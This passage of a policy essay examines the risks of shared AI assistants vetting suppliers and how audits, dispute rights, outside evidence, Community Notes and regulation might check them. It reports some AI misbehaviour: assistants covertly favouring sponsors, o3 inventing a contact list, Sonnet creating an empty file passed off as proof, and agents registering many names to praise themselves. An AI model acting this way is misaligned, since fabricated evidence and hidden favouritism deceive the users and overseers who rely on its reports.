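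These are forecasts, and Forethought is unsure about parts of them. It doubts that building such tools earlier makes bad lock-in more likely, because some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway. It also says that leaving this advantage to others might be bad if the people who worry about lock-in chose not to compete.

### Can people leave?

Recent market shares are evidence against strong lock-in. Comscore estimates that ChatGPT's share of US prompts fell by 20 percentage points in half a year. But 13 of those points went to Gemini, so the two leaders together still had 80%. Comscore also counted prompts rather than people, so some users may have added a second assistant without giving up the first.

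Google can promote Gemini through its search engine and through Android, its phone software, so a user's choice may partly reflect what was already on the phone. In July 2026 the EU ordered Google to share search data and open Android to competing AI services, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). The order should make switching easier in Europe.

People switch assistants when they are dissatisfied, but being steered may not make them dissatisfied. In the bookshop experiment, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was trying to persuade them. When it did so openly, only 22% reported noticing any bias. An assistant that is slow or often obviously wrong may lose users to competitors, but competition is a weak check on one that quietly favours a partner.

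Asking a rival model can expose some of this bias. Models often choose different products, so if one keeps recommending a partner's fittings and others don't, the brewer has reason to be suspicious. The comparison helps less with news sites, where models tend to agree, or if every provider has its own sponsors.

Models with downloadable weights are a stronger check, because the best of them trail the best closed models by only months. In Maier and colleagues' test they followed a sponsor's instructions about as readily as OpenAI's models did, but anyone who runs their own copy writes the instructions and can also change the model. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Few people will ever run a model themselves, but if users lose trust in a provider, any company can offer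 them one of these models instead. That company would still need a search index, and the model would keep most of what it had learned about firms' reputations.

### Can regulators step in?

One visible company is easier to regulate than thousands of separate advisers, and the Google cases show that regulators can act, but slowly. The final judgment came seven years after the shopping fine, and two years after that the Commission found that Google was still favouring its own comparison service.

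A bias in an assistant's answers would be harder to prove than one in a search page, where anyone could see Google's boxes. ChatGPT's recommendations vary from one request to the next, so an investigator would need many answers. If an assistant recommended a partner 25% of the time and an equally good rival 20% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 1,100 answers for each. Regulators can also demand internal records, as the Commission did four times in its latest investigation of Google.

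A government that can order a company to change its rankings could also misuse that power. The EU's rule limits the risk, because it requires Google to treat its own services like everyone else's but doesn't let the Commission choose which firm comes first. A rule requiring an assistant to be neutral about politicians gives officials much more discretion, because somebody has to decide what counts as neutral.

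## What would make shared vetting safer, and at what cost?

A buyer can ask a second assistant today for almost nothing. Most other remedies require someone to gather evidence, build a system or change the law.

### Asking a second model

Suppose two assistants, like those in an earlier example, each misjudge 10% of sound suppliers and 10% of unsound ones, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. If the brewer buys only when both approve, she accepts 5.5% of unsound suppliers instead of 10%. But she also turns away 14.5% of sound ones instead of 10%, so her extra safety harms some honest suppliers. Adding more assistants soon stops helping, since Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes.

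Shared vetting is safer if the assistants don't see each other's answers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes four AI agents that were organising an event together in 2025. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a convincing name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The agents came from more than one company, and Reid and colleagues conclude that mixing models gives real but limited protection. They recommend hiding each model's first answer from the others.

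Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* suggests treating unanimous agreement on an unclear case as a possible warning sign. It also recommends adding checks that work differently, such as human review or fixed rules. A simple program that looks up a company's registration number can't assess the quality of the firm, but a language model's errors about the firm won't affect the result.

### Combining evaluators into one

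Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared evaluator can in principle always do at least as well as separate ones, because its operator could run all the separate evaluators and reproduce whatever outcome they would have reached. It can also do better, because it can use every opinion in every decision, while with separate evaluators each buyer uses only her own.

Hedden and Raghavan tested this in simulations of firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. Each firm's estimate of a candidate was the true value plus a random error, and the true values varied twice as widely as the errors. Firms hired the best people when they all used the average of the separate estimates. They did almost as well when each used its own estimate, and somewhat worse when they all shared one unaveraged estimate.

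The benefit of averaging depends on the errors being independent. In these simulations, a single estimate was typically off by 0.5, and the average of ten was off by 0.16. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be off by 0.37.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would build such an evaluator. One firm's algorithm might use a personality test and another's might use social media posts, and collecting both for every candidate could cost more than the extra accuracy is worth. To include hiring managers' opinions, the operator would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

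A combined evaluator would also give vendors a single score to game, and whoever set the weights would influence every verdict. If buyers could get the combined verdict cheaply, they might stop paying for the separate evaluators it depends on.

### Letting chance decide some cases

A lottery could help people whom every evaluator rejects. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 3 million job applicants screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among those who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict.

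*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues that fairness often requires some randomness when a resource is scarce. It draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person with a claim to a good deserves a chance of getting it, even if someone else has a stronger claim. It adds that always choosing the same people prevents decision-makers from learning about the others.

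Lotteries make decisions less accurate. Suppose two people apply for a job, and one has a 60% chance of doing it well and the other 40%. An employer who always picks the stronger applicant succeeds 60% of the time, while one who holds a lottery weighted 60 to 40 succeeds 52% of the time.

Hedden and Raghavan also question whether lotteries are fairer. They think that when claims are unequal, fairness may require giving the good to the person with the strongest claim. Even if fairness requires a lottery, a badly weighted one can be worse than none. If the fair chances were 90% and 10%, always choosing the stronger candidate would be closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

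Lotteries are even less suitable for supplier checks, because an unsound supplier has no claim to an order. In the earlier example of 1,000 suppliers, an evaluator rejected 80 sound ones and 180 unsound ones. If ten buyers each gave every rejected supplier a 10% chance, 65% of both groups would find at least one customer, and 69% of the orders placed this way would go to unsound suppliers.

A more selective approach is to favour firms with short records. Algorithms that use an *upper confidence bound* rank each option by the best performance the evidence still makes plausible. Suppose an established supplier has delivered 390 of 500 orders on time, and a new one has delivered three of five. With 95% confidence intervals, the established firm's true rate could be as high as about 82% and the new firm's as high as about 95%, so the new firm gets the next order. If it keeps delivering late,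 its upper bound falls and the orders stop. The buyer would risk less if the trial order were small, or if the evaluator refunded the deposit when the supplier failed.

### Evidence from outside the models

A less accurate check can be more useful than a second assistant if its mistakes are independent of the first assistant's. In the same example, the evaluator approved 720 sound suppliers and 20 unsound ones. A second assistant like the one above, with an error correlation of 0.5, would catch nine of the 20. Suppose phoning a former customer gives the wrong impression 20% of the time, twice the assistant's error rate, but these errors are independent of the assistant's. The calls would catch 16 of the 20.

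The calls would also give a bad impression of 144 of the 720 sound suppliers, while the second assistant would reject only 36. So a bad reference is a better reason to investigate a supplier further than to reject it. The brewer could order one fitting and test it under pressure.

The brewer would learn more by choosing the former customer herself from delivery records, if she can get them, than by asking the supplier for references. A supplier that disappointed six of its 20 customers can still name three satisfied ones. Records of completed transactions are harder to fake than praise, but a dishonest firm can still trade with itself or with friends.

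AI agents that check one another need similar records, and Reid and colleagues say no reputation system now in use is adequate. A single agent can register under many names and recommend itself. Researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only about 17,000 people behind its 1.5 million agents. Language models that summarise agents' reports also give praise too much weight compared with criticism. Reid and colleagues suggest tying each agent to a verified person or company, and rewarding agents for reporting bad experiences. Verified identities would make privacy harder to protect and require an issuer that everyone trusts.

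Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of human-checked reference data maintained by libraries, universities and similar institutions. They have scientific, historical and cultural knowledge in mind, but public registers of companies, inspections and court judgments could serve a similar purpose in vetting. An assistant that had checked a register of lawsuits could have found that Minnesota had never sued Wolf River Electric. A register's maintainers must not copy entries from the assistants that rely on it. They also need a quick way to correct errors, because every assistant that uses the register would repeat them.

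### Random audits

An evaluator's operator can estimate the evaluator's error rate by checking a random sample of its verdicts against ground truth. If 2% of its approvals are wrong, checking 150 random approvals has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because the chance that all 150 are correct is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a wrong approval when it comes up. An auditor who reads the same four reviews as the assistant may make the same mistake. If the auditor overlooks nine out of ten wrong approvals, the chance of finding at least one falls to 26%.

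An audit of this size can detect a problem but doesn't measure it precisely. If the auditor finds three wrong approvals among the 150, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4% to 5.7%. A random sample is also likely to miss favouritism towards a single firm, which complaints and targeted tests are better at finding.

Shared evaluators are cheaper to audit per buyer, because the number of checks needed hardly depends on how many people use the verdicts. Suppose an audit takes 150 checks at $300 each, or $45,000 in total. If 10,000 buyers share one evaluator, the audit costs $4.50 per buyer. If they are split evenly among ten evaluators, each needing its own audit, the cost rises to $45 per buyer.

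Auditors should check rejections too, or the evaluator can look accurate by approving only the safest firms. An auditor who placed small orders with 30 of the 260 rejected suppliers would expect about nine to be sound.

Randomising decisions can make auditing harder. Bommasani and colleagues could work out how applicants would have fared with employers they never applied to, because the hiring algorithms always gave the same result for the same application. If an evaluator uses a lottery, its operator needs to record each draw so that an auditor can reproduce the result.

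### The right to dispute a verdict

Audits measure errors across all cases but don't correct the verdict on a particular person. American law has a procedure for correcting individual errors in credit reporting, where a few evaluators have long influenced people's access to loans, jobs and homes. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender, employer or landlord who turns someone down because of a report must tell the person and name the agency that supplied it. The person can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes.

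The agency normally has 30 days to investigate. It must pass the dispute to whoever supplied the information, often a bank, and must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. If the investigation doesn't settle the dispute, the person can add a short statement to the file.

Errors are common even with these rights. In a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study of 1,001 people, published in 2013, 26% found at least one potentially important error in their credit reports. About one in five participants got a correction after a dispute, and about one in 20 had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan. In a 2015 FTC follow-up with 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved, nearly 70% still believed some of the information was wrong.

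When someone disputes an entry in a credit report, the agencies often just ask the bank that supplied it to check its own records. If those records are wrong, the bank confirms the mistake, and it may have sent the same mistake to all three national agencies. An AI provider would have the same problem if it responded to a complaint by having its model reread the same web pages. Disputes work better when the person can submit new evidence and someone else reviews it.

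The act probably doesn't cover most of what AI assistants do. It applies to reports about individuals, so it wouldn't help a maker of fittings. It also applies only to organisations that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply such reports to others. A general-purpose assistant that answers a landlord's question about a tenant doesn't clearly fit that description, though specialised services are more likely to. In 2012 the FTC fined Spokeo, a people-search site that marketed its profiles to recruiters without following the act. In January 2026 job applicants sued Eightfold, whose software scores candidates for employers, arguing that the act covers those scores.

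European law may go further. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that when SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, produces a person's score, that can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. European data-protection law restricts such decisions and often lets people contest them, but it too protects people rather than companies.

Extending dispute rights to AI verdicts would cost money, partly because dishonest firms would file disputes too. If all 260 rejected suppliers in the example disputed their verdicts and each investigation cost $50, the total would be $13,000, or about $160 per correction if investigators corrected all 80 mistakes. Marchal and colleagues also suggest a public log of retractions, which could alert people who had already relied on a false statement.

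### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree support it. This protects against a majority with one political outlook and against a single company that wants to decide what is true.

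The software predicts how volunteer *u* will rate note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this volunteer's ratings are. The values f_u and f_n place the volunteer and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is high when the two match. The remaining term, i_n, is the support that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains. X shows a note if i_n reaches 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some other tests. If only one side likes a note, the software attributes most of its support to the shared viewpoint, so i_n stays low.

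*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) explains why the process is slow. The software in effect starts every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness, so that a few early votes can't decide the outcome. If the average rating is 0.6 higher than the other terms predict, a note needs 18 ratings to reach the threshold. Many never get that many. X shows about 9% of notes, and they appear 26 hours after the post on average, by which time most people who will see the post have already seen it. Meta, which uses a similar system, publishes about 6% of its notes. It has decided the system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

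Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of several notes X has already shown. In a replay of past data, this rule published 75% of the notes X had shown, typically about an hour earlier than X did. It also published almost 36,000 notes that X had not shown. Volunteers rated these additional notes about as highly as those that only X's rule had published.

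Faster publication may make manipulation easier, and the present system is already vulnerable. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's software on simulated ratings. Even with honest raters, the software usually failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they knew to be helpful, it published no helpful notes. The software is designed to exclude raters who often disagree with the final result, but a group this large can change that result. Real saboteurs might be less consistent than the simulated ones.

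AI now writes many Community Notes on X. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and AI write notes but only people rate them, and X opened the system to AI writers that September. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system, reports that the largest AI writer, X's own Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X showed as helpful in June 2026. X also introduced notes in February 2026 that its Grok model drafts and volunteers help revise (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

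Independent evidence suggests that AI can write good fact-checking notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes written by their own AI system with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among people with strong views, especially on the right. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI notes usually appeared later and had less time to collect ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

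These results measure what raters find helpful, which may not be what is true. The Community Writer's developers train it on past ratings, so it could learn to satisfy raters without becoming more accurate. Monoculture is also a new risk, because if most notes come from one writer, the system will tend to miss whatever that writer misses. Raters can't fill those gaps, since they can only judge notes that have been written. On 42% of posts with a helpful note, only AI had proposed any notes. Miller and colleagues think people saw no need to write an alternative, but volunteers may also be leaving the work to AI.

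This approach works better for checking popular claims than for vetting small suppliers. A viral post attracts many raters with opposing politics, while the brewer's supplier has four reviews and no obvious opposing sides. Both sides can also agree and be wrong, and an accurate note may never appear if one side refuses to accept it.

### Publishing how an evaluator works

Truong and colleagues could test X's system because its code is public. Meta and TikTok have not released theirs. Laprevotte also used X's code to find that a mildly positive rating can lower a note's score enough to stop X from showing it. Outsiders would have struggled to find this scoring flaw from the published notes alone.

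Publishing everything would also help people who want to game the system. A vendor that knows which words trigger a filter can avoid them. Secrecy offers only limited protection, but it can slow attackers down. One compromise is to publish error rates, sources and corrections, while showing the details of fraud filters only to auditors. Another is to delay publication. X waits 48 hours before releasing data on which notes it has shown, which is soon enough for research but makes the data less useful to someone trying to manipulate a vote in progress.

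An explanation can also mislead its reader. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people either ignored complex explanations or trusted a system too much just because it gave one. A short answer with links to the evidence would probably help the brewer more than a long account of the model's reasoning.

### What regulators have proposed

Financial regulators have given the most thought to shared dependence on AI models, partly because of the 2008 crisis. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, warned that firms' reliance on a few AI providers could create vulnerabilities, and that common models and data could make firms trade, lend and set prices in similar ways. It called on authorities to collect better data and check whether their rules were adequate. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that a weakness in a widely used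 model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit.

The EU already makes financial firms keep a register of their technology contracts, and its authorities supervise the providers they consider critical. This helps if a provider fails or suffers a cyberattack. It is less useful against correlated errors, because a bank that uses three unrelated providers looks diversified even if their models make the same mistakes. Regulators would have to give the models the same test cases and compare their errors to find the shared ones.

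The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2024 guidance on generative AI lists "algorithmic monocultures" among the risks that go beyond any single organisation. The guidance is voluntary, and a company that follows it can't find out by itself which models everyone else uses.

Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government, published in August 2026, examines this problem in detail but makes no policy recommendations. A company that runs all the agents in a system can choose different models for them and check their conclusions against outside facts. Companies that share a marketplace can agree to test their agents together and report incidents to one another. On the open internet, nobody can see how many other agents rely on the same model. Reid and colleagues discuss circuit breakers, like those that halt trading in a stock market crash, that might stop a false warning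 from spreading between evaluators. But no one has the authority to halt services across many companies, and an operator that tried might lack legal protection.

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have suggested going much further and making it illegal for one company or its algorithm to dominate hiring or lending across a whole sector. This would limit that company's power and the reach of its own mistakes. But it could force some people to use a less accurate evaluator, and it would do little about mistakes that all the evaluators share.

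### Which checks are worth their cost?

For a pair of headphones, one assistant is usually enough. If it is wrong, the buyer can return them.

The brewer can decide how thoroughly to check a supplier based on the size of her deposit. In the running example, 2.7% of approved suppliers are unsound. Suppose she would lose her whole deposit to an unsound supplier, and that calling a former customer costs her $10 in time and exposes 80% of unsound suppliers. The call would prevent an average loss of $4.32 on a $200 deposit, which is less than the call costs, and $432 on a $20,000 deposit. It is worth making once the deposit exceeds about $460, or somewhat more if bad references sometimes lead her to reject good suppliers. For a large order, she should also inspect a sample and hold back part of the payment until the fittings arrive. If a fitting could injure someone by failing, she should test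 the fittings regardless of the deposit.

A provider should count the losses of all its users together. If 100,000 buyers each pay a $200 deposit on its advice, their expected losses come to $540,000. A $45,000 audit is worthwhile if it prevents a twelfth of those losses, even though no single buyer would pay for it.

Neither calculation includes the harm to people the evaluator wrongly rejects. A landlord who turns down a good tenant can usually find another, but the tenant may be turned down everywhere if every landlord asks the same assistant. When a verdict affects someone's job, home, credit or reputation for honesty, that person needs to know about it, see the evidence and get a review from someone who can look beyond the evaluator's sources. The law will probably have to require these protections, because the people who rely on the verdict have little reason to pay for them.
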